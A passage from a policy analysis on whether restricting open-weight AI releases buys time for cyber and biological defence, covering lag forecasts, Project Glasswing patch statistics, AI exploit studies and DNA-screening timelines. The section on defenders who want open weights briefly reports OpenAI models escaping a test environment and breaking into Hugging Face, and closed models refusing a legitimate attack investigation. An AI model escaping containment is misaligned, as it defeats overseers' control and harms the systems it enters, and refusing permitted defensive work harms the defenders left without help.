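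Nobody has measured the homegrown share well enough to tell how risky an American slowdown would be, but a government that only wants to delay the publication of weights doesn't need to know this.

### Whether restraint spreads

If an American restriction led the Chinese government to adopt one too, the delay would last much longer than any lag measured so far. The restriction would lose some of its effect if it led Chinese companies to release weights sooner. There is a little evidence for each outcome.

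Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's June order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models, and advertised it as a model anyone could use regardless of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. The order may have prompted the advertising, but Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order moved the release by days or weeks at most. It also cut off foreign customers specifically, which gave them a reason to look for a supplier elsewhere. A rule against publishing dangerous weights to anyone would offend foreign customers less because it wouldn't single them out, but it would still leave customers looking for an open model.

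Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the United States does not need to wait for China to act, because China has regulated AI for years. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the security filing that China requires for public services. But this requirement applies to services inside China and has not stopped anyone from publishing weights to the rest of the world, so it would not lengthen the delay.

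Z.ai and Moonshot showed restraint while American companies were free to publish weights. American officials had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation in July, but nobody outside the two companies knows whether that influenced them. If Webster is right about the Chinese government's motives, a serious attack on Chinese networks would do more to bring about a matching restriction than an American restriction would. An American restriction might still help in negotiations, because American diplomats could hardly ask China to withhold weights that American companies were free to publish.

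### A forecast in three parts

The causes of the lag are uncertain and some push in opposite directions, so a government would do better to plan for three lags than for one. The figures below are judgements about how long Chinese open-weight models will take to match the general ability of closed models released in the first half of 2027. The last column assumes that, without the restriction, an American company would publish an equally capable model after six months, about as long as Amazon's Ergo took.

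| Forecast | Lag | Conditions | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 months | Distillation and overseas chips remain easy to get | None |
| Middle | 7 months | Both become harder to get, with many leaks | 1 month |
| High | 12 months | Both mostly end | 6 months |

The low forecast is near the short end of recent results on public indexes. The middle forecast is Epoch AI's average since 2023, and falls between the 2026 public-index results and the longer lags on private tests. The high forecast is DeepSeek's nine months without distillation plus the three months from a slower release schedule, and is below the longest gap Epoch AI has recorded. The middle forecast deserves the most weight, but the high one is more plausible than it was before November.

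The delay gained changes proportionally much more than the lag. If the lag grows from seven months to twelve, it less than doubles, but the delay becomes six times as long because the American release would come first by a wide margin. The squeeze on Chinese developers could therefore turn a restriction that would have achieved nothing in 2026 into one that gains half a year of delay.

For hacking, a government should start with a lag estimate a month or two lower, given AISI's estimate and how quickly GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. For biology, it has no good reason to prefer any one of the three.

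Several events should change the forecast:

- If a Chinese open model matches November's Claude Fable 5.2 by early February, and the match holds up on private tests, the low forecast becomes the best guess. If none has matched it by early June, the lag is already seven months and the high forecast becomes more likely.
- If Google blocks distillation as firmly as Anthropic and OpenAI do, the middle forecast should rise by a month or two. It should rise further if Chinese developers then report long delays without finding another source.
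- After February 17, data centres that serve large Chinese customers need licences. If the Commerce Department grants them freely, or the centres carry on without them, the chip rule should add little to the forecast.
- If Z.ai publishes GLM-5.5 by January and it is close to the frontier, the reports of a crisis were exaggerated. A release after March, or a weak model, would support them.
- If the Chinese government starts reviewing open releases, or the leading companies stop publishing their best models, the forecast has to start again from the next holdout, which at present is probably France.

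## Using the time to fix software

Delaying the spread of hacking ability protects people only if someone fixes software before the delay ends. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether defenders can do that. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model to look for flaws in important software, mainly their own. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). Open-weight models roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits at the end of August, so the first group had a head start of four to five months.

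Glasswing is a rough natural experiment in which a few defenders had an ability well before everyone else. But Anthropic imposed the delay itself, on a closed model whose weights nobody was about to publish, so the case can't show whether a law would have gained any time. Anthropic also chose who got the model and helped them use it. A ban on publishing weights doesn't give defenders access to anything, so on its own it would probably achieve less than Glasswing did.

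### What Mozilla achieved

The clearest success is the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that visiting a web page could be enough to trigger them. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420. That total fits Mozilla's own chart, which shows 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026.

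Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%, so it doesn't account for the whole jump. That total is the 271 plus about a third of the 111 others that Mozilla found. Mozilla found another third of the 111 with other AI models and the rest with older techniques. Outsiders reported the remaining 41 bugs. Monthly fixes had also more than doubled before April. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

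Mozilla was also unusually well prepared. It had already built software that ran models over its code, tested each suspected flaw and removed duplicates, so it only had to swap in the new model. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and a project with two volunteers could not have fixed 423 bugs in a month, whatever model it used.

An attacker usually needs to combine flaws to break into Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mozilla's logs show the models repeatedly trying one way out of these protections and failing, because Mozilla had earlier changed the design to block that whole route. Design changes like this protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they are a good use of a delay, but they take longer than fixing single bugs.

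Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most hopeful argument for a temporary head start. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. Mozilla argues that a program like Firefox contains a finite number of them, that people could in principle have found every flaw an AI model found, and that defenders can now find the rest cheaply. If so, even a short delay could bring a lasting benefit, because the flaws fixed during it would stay fixed after attackers get the same model.

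Mozilla concedes that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand and add flaws as fast as anyone removes them. There is also some evidence that finding existing flaws takes longer than the head start lasted. When Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM-5.3 against Firefox, their attacks on the newest versions in October relied partly on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Mozilla is one of the best-prepared defenders in the world, and after six months with Mythos Preview its browser still had at least one serious flaw that an open-weight model could exploit.

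### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Results for the other Glasswing partners are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Outsiders can only measure Anthropic's separate effort to scan open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

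By May 22, that effort had turned up far more suspected flaws than maintainers had fixed. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

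Two later counts include flaws of every severity. The June figures come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as Cornelißen reports them.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | High and critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June 7 | All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
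| November 2 | All | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much worse figure of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, which is under 1%. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and marked only 15 more as fixed.

Both numbers in that comparison are misleading. Anthropic (2026) defines the larger one as every suspected flaw the model reported, before anyone had checked it. The 217 covers only flaws with the status "fixed" in one public record, while the dashboard counts 629 for which a patch has landed. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about twice the 217. The 12% in the table is the fairer measure, though it is still a low share after seven months.

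People are the main bottleneck. Security firms had reviewed about 6,400 of the findings, or 17%, by November, and Anthropic says human review limits the rate. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly. Others asked for reports without waiting for a review, and nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports had gone out by October.

Checking a reported flaw can take a maintainer hours. In May, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined five Mythos findings described as confirmed and found that one was a real flaw, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Claude also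 rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. In one comparison cited by Cornelißen, it rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

So some of the unfixed 88% may not matter much. If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, software has become safer than we would expect from that share. This is hard to check because Anthropic keeps the details of most unfixed flaws secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in June that the company was asking people to trust it, and found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches.

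VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders fixed them in time, so the number doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

Flaws can be fixed much faster when the people who receive a report control the code and have time to work on it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers patched over 2,100 flaws using the tool with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the faster pace to companies fixing their own code. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a company effort that has done the same kind of work on other people's software. Cornelißen's small project checked 120 flaws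 and reported them, with proof, to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. None of this required exclusive access to the best model. A government that paid for reviewers and maintainers might get more fixes from a short delay than from a longer one without them.

Z.ai did much less to prepare for GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, its list of flaws had 2,436 findings, and it had disclosed 53 of them, about 2%. According to Axios, Z.ai gave selected security partners early access under controlled conditions. Two weeks after the announcement, the weights were public, and anyone could use them to look for the undisclosed flaws.

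### From a report to a protected computer

A flaw stops being dangerous when users have installed the fix, and each earlier stage takes time. The figures below are the best recent ones, but they come from organisations that are faster than most.

| Stage | Recent figure |
|---|---|
| Found | 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6; hundreds of serious flaws per Glasswing partner in a month |
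| Reported | 5,087 reports from 37,966 suspected flaws by November 2 |
| Fixed | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview |
| Shipped | A median of 19 days from public fix to release for Firefox flaws fixed early in 2026 |
| Installed | Seven days to reach 90% of devices under Microsoft's Windows Autopatch, with a forced restart on day 11 |

The last two rows come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). A flaw that went through the last three stages at these speeds would take 44 days to get from the report to the forced restart. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which could cut the 44 days to about a month.

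Most flaws take longer to fix than the two-week average Anthropic published in May, which leaves out slow fixes because many maintainers had only just received their reports. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it private for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If a maintainer finished a patch just before the 90-day deadline and users needed the full 45 days to install it, the process would take 135 days. Mythos Preview's head start lasted about 143 days, from the launch of Glasswing to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. On a 135-day schedule, a flaw had to be reported in about the first week to be patched and installed before the head start ended, so a report in June came too late.

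Companies are often even slower at the last stage. Xiao and colleagues write that businesses typically take many weeks or months to deal with a flaw. Industrial control systems and medical devices can take longest, because many can be updated only during fixed maintenance windows or only by the manufacturer. If a power plant stops for maintenance once a year, a five-month delay has less than an even chance of including a stop.

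A restriction that gains a month of delay gives defenders another month to continue their existing work. At the average rate since April, that would mean about 90 more open-source fixes from Anthropic's scanning, plus an unknown number from the partners. Defenders would fix more in a month if maintainers were working through a backlog of reports that reviewers had already checked, and much less if everyone were still waiting for reviewers.

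### Attacks built from published fixes

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed and attack anyone who has not updated. Security researchers call such flaws N-days. Working out an attack from a fix used to take scarce experts a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

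Two studies in 2026 tested how much AI models shorten this. In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages, and 21 fixes for the core of Windows. In October, Ament and colleagues reported their attacks on Firefox and Chrome with GLM-5.3, giving the model only information that was public when each browser version came out.

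| Model | Target | Tested | Working attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Firefox's code engine alone | 18 fixes | 8 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview | Core of Windows | 21 fixes | 8 | About $2,000 each |
| GLM-5.3 | Complete Firefox browser | 6 releases | 6 | About $1,000 each |
| GLM-5.3 | Complete Chrome browser | Not stated | 0 | About $100,000 in total |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The first fix it exploited was public for 18 days before Mozilla shipped it. On Windows, it would have finished all eight attacks before Autopatch delivered the updates to any device.

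These tests leave out some of an attacker's work. The Firefox attacks in the June study ran against one component, without the rest of the browser's protections. The Windows attacks give full control of a machine to someone who can already run programs on it, so an attacker would first have to gain that access some other way. Real attackers also have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

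The October study is closer to a real attack because it used the whole browser. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The $1,000 is what one more attack costs once everything is working. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. Few unsophisticated hackers would spend that much to get started, although the researchers describe their setup as imitating one. A group that paid for the setup could reuse it cheaply or sell it. The failure against Chrome shows that good defences can still hold, but the researchers don't consider it strong evidence that a better model or better instructions would fail too.

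Together, the two studies show that the gated release made publishing fixes safer for a time. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 produced only two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards off. While attackers had only models of that strength, they were less likely to turn a published fix into an attack within hours. That protection ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and a longer delay would have extended it to every fix published in the meantime.

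Delay won't end the problem, because programs will always need fixes, but defenders can use the time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think might not be fast enough. If fixes become public evenly through the week and each one ships in the next release, about five in seven would be visible for more than two days before users could get them, which is longer than GLM-5.3 needed in these tests. Only some of those fixes would lead to a usable attack, but an attacker needs just one or two.

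Mozilla could also keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, as the researchers recommend. That may not be enough for open-source projects that discuss their work in public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before a patch was public. A reader commenting on the post cites a report that puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which would mean that attacks tend to begin a week before the fix. If that second-hand figure is right, faster updates will do nothing about many of the flaws attackers use.

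### The risk of patching too fast

Companies usually test an update before installing it everywhere, because a bad one can stop their systems from working. Shortening the tests protects them from attackers sooner but makes such failures more likely. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials gave this warning in November 2026, after a run of failures at large organisations.

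The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA's network fault grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Some of the problems appeared to come from routine updates or security patches. The director of national intelligence linked the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer.

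The evidence that AI caused the cluster is weak. The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, and a defect that had sat unnoticed since the summer is not obviously a result of haste. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up*, blames decades of underinvestment in old systems. But old, neglected systems are also the most likely to break when someone patches them in a hurry, so underinvestment and haste are compatible explanations. Part of the benefit of a delay may therefore be that hospitals, banks and airlines can test their updates properly.

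### Defenders who want open weights

Restricting weights keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, which meant sending them the attackers' real commands and code. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

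Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own hardware, so it didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone else. The model went through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the order of the attack, identified the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days.

This is good evidence that defenders need some capable model that won't refuse their requests, but weaker evidence against delaying the release of the most capable weights. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models in hacking, and it was good enough to analyse an attack by stronger models. It was also Chinese, so an American restriction on domestic developers would have left it available. Uren uses the case to argue against a ban on foreign open models, which would have made it unavailable.

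The usual reply is that closed developers can give vetted defenders what they need without publishing model weights. By May, Anthropic had a programme that lifted some safeguards for approved security professionals. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a broader version from August. Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Security companies are building the model into their products in the same way. Users never talk to the model directly, so a criminal who got hold of an account could not simply ask it to write an attack.

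Giving approved users freer access works reasonably well for finding and fixing flaws. It works less well for an investigation like Hugging Face's, because nobody knows in advance what an investigator will need to ask. A company would need approval before it was attacked, and would have to be willing to send its data to the developer. The developer also decides who qualifies and can change the terms.

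Small organisations are the most likely to be left out. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language was still asking for access to Glasswing in September, five months after it began, and was using his own Claude account and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in the meantime. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but it is starting with a small number of larger grants, and credits don't provide people to check reports and write patches. A rural clinic or a small water company usually writes no software. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that models can now do much of the finding and fixing, and that the hard part left is deploying the fixes. The clinic would need somebody to install the update and a way to keep treating patients if it fails.

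## Using the time to prepare for biological attacks

Most defences against a disease need laboratories, factories, trained staff or building work, whereas a browser maker can send a finished fix to every user within weeks. A delay long enough to fix hundreds of software flaws may therefore end before these defences are ready.

### Amodei's argument and the industry's

In late July 2026, many technology companies signed Microsoft's open letter supporting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He accepted much of the letter, but not its claim that broad access to AI abilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave biology as his example. He worried that a capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained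 materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

That programme is a mixed example. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine 11 months later. The defence took years only if one includes the time spent making enough doses and vaccinating people, which one probably should, because a vaccine doesn't protect people until they receive it. Researchers also had earlier work on related coronaviruses to draw on, and might need longer for a less familiar pathogen.

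The companies' claim is most plausible for defensive work that consists of design and analysis. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports from a workshop that AI can help detect biological agents, trace who used them and develop treatments quickly. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes an example in which researchers in three countries found ways that AI could defeat the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix the weaknesses.

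Even with free access to a model's weights, people still have to run clinical trials and build vaccine factories, which are the slow parts of preparing vaccines. Laboratories that design vaccines can often use a closed model instead. These laboratories may meet the same kind of refusals that stopped Hugging Face's investigators, which is a good reason to give vetted biologists freer access.

Amodei wants testing before release to determine whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Testing can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how long a government takes to stock masks or a company takes to make a vaccine. The past record of each defence is better evidence of how long those take.

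### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires DNA, which many laboratories order from companies that make it. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Benchtop machines now let laboratories make DNA themselves, so newer rules cover the machines too.

A government can write a screening rule quickly. President Biden called for one in his executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, and the White House science office (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) six months later. Its replacement took three times as long. In May 2025 the White House ordered a revision within 90 days, but in July 2026 Congress's researchers still couldn't determine whether anyone had finished it, according to Legis1 (2026). The new policy came out on November 5, 2026, and will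 be in full force in October 2027. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the government's first voluntary guidance to 2010, so a requirement backed by real checks will have taken 17 years.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy DNA and benchtop machines for making it only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding. CITI Program's *National Policy for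 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress could change that, and NTI wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of a law passing. If Congress passed one early in 2027, the rules could arrive in 2028. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal Science, quotes American specialists who welcome the policy but see other gaps. For example, the policy doesn't apply to benchtop machines already in use, and people can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

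Suppliers bear most of the cost of screening, which seems modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening tools have made compliance cheaper. The benefit estimate is less certain than the cost estimate because it depends on a guess about how often attacks would happen without screening.

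Not every country requires screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders, either. Since 2024, Britain has relied on guidance rather than law, in the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that ministers were considering a law in August. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes screening across Europe as largely voluntary. The European Commission wants EU-wide rules because national ones differ or don't exist, and its draft law lists synthetic sequences that would need controls and tracing. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, would go further and require licences for buyers of worrying products, much as governments do for the ingredients of illegal drugs.

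The Commission proposed that law on December 16, 2025, and Parliament was still considering it the following April (Amand-Eeckhout, *European biotech act*, 2026). The screening rules are part of a much larger biotechnology bill, so disputes unrelated to screening can delay them. In June, ministers were divided over how long drug companies should keep their monopolies (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026).

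Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, point out that many suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids in poorer countries have no screening mandate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American laboratories. A national restriction on weights could not spread this way, since nobody needs access to the American market to post a model online. Wider screening will still take years. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, set a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

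### Noticing an outbreak

Disease surveillance means looking for early signs of an outbreak, for instance by testing sewage or tracking hospital visits. It can't stop an attack, but detecting the disease early lets every other response start sooner.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national sewage-testing programme in September 2020, about eight months after the first American COVID-19 case. A government can therefore start such a system fairly quickly in an emergency, but keeping a good one running between emergencies is harder. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring, and devotes a section to financing and governing a permanent system.

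The federal government would provide most of the money for such a system. Recommendations published by The Republic of Agora (2026) in February suggest that the arrangements were unsettled. They call for the government to put the CDC in charge of combining surveillance data from different departments, and for Congress to renew the main pandemic preparedness law and keep both the national stockpile and the agencies that develop emergency drugs.

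### Vaccines and drugs

The 100 Days Mission, the leading international plan for vaccines, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days in a future pandemic. G7 leaders welcomed it in June 2021, according to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021).

Most of the lags between closed and open models are longer than 100 days, but the 100 days start with an outbreak, regardless of who caused it or when the weights were released. Delaying the release of weights helps only by giving governments more time to build the laboratories, trial networks and factories that such a fast response needs.

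The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* reported in January 2026, four and a half years after the 2021 G7 summit, that the 100 Days Mission's target was not yet achievable in many areas. Its *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* found that research funding had fallen for most pathogens and types of product, and that the effort depended heavily on American money. Most candidate products were stuck at phase 1, the first small trials in people. Drugs were in the worst position, with less funding and fewer candidates. The secretariat is due to operate only until March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders.

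The outlook is better for known pathogens, because a government can prepare for them one at a time. Sandia National Laboratories counts the American smallpox stockpile, which has enough vaccine for everyone in the country, among the successes of biological defence. The stockpile was possible because a vaccine already existed. A few months is realistically enough time to order more doses of an existing vaccine, but not to develop a new one without the urgency of an outbreak.

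### Masks and clean air

Good masks and clean indoor air protect people against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. A government can sign a contract for masks in weeks and receive them within a few months if factories have spare capacity. It has to buy them before a pandemic, while other countries aren't all buying at once. Sobolik writes in *Pathogen as Policy* that early in the COVID-19 pandemic the United States was relying on China for masks and gloves.

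American rules make this harder than necessary. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticizes limits on which kinds of defence the federal bodies responsible for medical countermeasures may fund. It proposes that these bodies survey technologies other than drugs and consider buying them or paying to keep factories on standby. If a pandemic lasts for years, a standby factory matters more than a large stockpile of masks, because people will use up the stockpile.

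Indoor air treatment removes germs with ventilation and filters or kills them with ultraviolet light. ASHRAE, a society of ventilation engineers, wrote a standard for controlling airborne infection in about six months in 2023. Applying it is much slower, because each building needs its own equipment and the owner usually has to pay. Portable filters are quick to buy for a hospital ward or a classroom, but refitting most of a country's public buildings would surely take years. RAND (2025) studied how physical defences could protect civilians and calls its work "not precise or conclusive", so any timetable here is rough.

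### Which steps fit

Open models have mostly lagged closed ones by about four to ten months. That range is on the high side for the delay a restriction would gain, since the middle forecast for 2027 is only one month. Times marked "estimate" in the table are judgements, not records of past efforts.

| Step | Time | Fits in 4 months | Fits in 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for masks or portable air filters | Weeks to a few months (estimate) | Yes | Yes |
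| US screening framework of 2024, from order to text | 6 months | No | Yes |
| Indoor air standard | 6 months | No | Yes |
| Start of national sewage testing for COVID-19 | 8 months | No | Yes |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from genome to authorisation | 11 months | No | No |
| US screening policy of 2026, from text to full force | 11 months | No | No |
| Binding rules for all US suppliers, once a law passes | Up to 12 months, as NTI proposes | No | Possibly |
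| US screening policy of 2026, from order to text | 18 months | No | No |
| Readiness to make vaccines in 100 days | Over 4.5 years, unfinished | No | No |
| Refitting most public buildings | Years (estimate) | No | No |

Apart from the purchases and the sewage tests, the steps that fit within the delay consist of writing documents, and a screening rule protects nobody until suppliers follow it. But the table is too strict in one respect, because a delay can be useful even if it is shorter than the whole project. If a screening rule takes effect in month 11, delaying the release of dangerous weights from month 10 to month 12 means the rule is in effect before they come out.

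### Preparing before any model has the ability

Toner's adaptation buffer includes any warning that comes before the first closed model has the ability. If W is the length of that warning and L is the lag, then

buffer = W + L

Suppose the warning comes 12 months ahead and the lag would be six months without a restriction. Defenders would then have 18 months to prepare. In the middle forecast for 2027, a restriction lengthens the lag to seven months, which gives defenders 19 months. In the high forecast, it lengthens the lag to 12 months, which gives them 24. A project that takes 20 months would be ready in time only in the high forecast.

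AI developers have already warned about their models' biological abilities. Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and pointed to OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would reach its "high" level of biological ability, according to War on the Rocks, which also reports a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory work. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI had also disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts in biology.

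These warnings are about knowledge, and people can still disagree widely about how close an attack is. War on the Rocks adds that AI design tools could not yet create a pandemic-capable pathogen from scratch. The Star reported that scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses by August 2026, but a new virus may not be able to infect people or spread among them.

Early warning answers the claim that there is no time to prepare, but it also makes the restriction less important. Governments have had about 18 months since OpenAI's warning, much longer than any delay forecast for 2027. They could start nearly all of these preparations without restricting anyone's weights, and if they have wasted most of those 18 months, one or two more months would probably not help much.

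Forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier might lengthen the time to prepare, with fewer drawbacks than restricting releases. Companies find out what their models can do by having specialists try to get dangerous help from them, and many of the best specialists are not American. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that under US export law, sharing some biological information with a foreign colleague counts as an export, even inside the United States. Getting permission can take a month or more, and companies want to finish testing in weeks, so they may leave out foreign experts and learn less, or cut the tests short.

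If paperwork delays a warning by a month, the delay cancels everything the restriction gains in the middle forecast. Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance and narrow exemptions for genuine safety tests. The agencies can also approve repeated sharing with named people for several years at a time, so they can solve part of the problem under the existing rules.

### Fewer months of exposure

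A delay can also be worthwhile even if no defence is ready when it ends. Suppose a country will finish its preparations in three years regardless. If dangerous weights come out in month ten instead of month four, people spend six fewer months exposed to attackers who have the model while the defences are incomplete. This benefit requires only some chance of an attack in each of those months, so it remains even if defence takes years, as Amodei points out.

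The argument depends on the completion date staying where it is. Officials who think they have longer may work more slowly, and then the period of exposure would start later but last just as long. The White House missed its own screening deadline by 15 months even without that reason to slow down. The argument is also stronger for impulsive attackers, who might never act if they could not get the weights during those six months. A patient group could wait for the weights, and would then be stopped only if the police found it in the meantime or the defences had improved enough.

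### Whether warnings have made governments act

Warnings about AI have produced some rules. The clearest case is the 2024 screening framework, which came directly from an executive order on AI. The link is weaker for the 2026 policy. The White House ordered that revision in May 2025, a month before OpenAI's warning, so the warning can't have prompted it, though later ones may have helped get it finished. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The policy appeared five months later.

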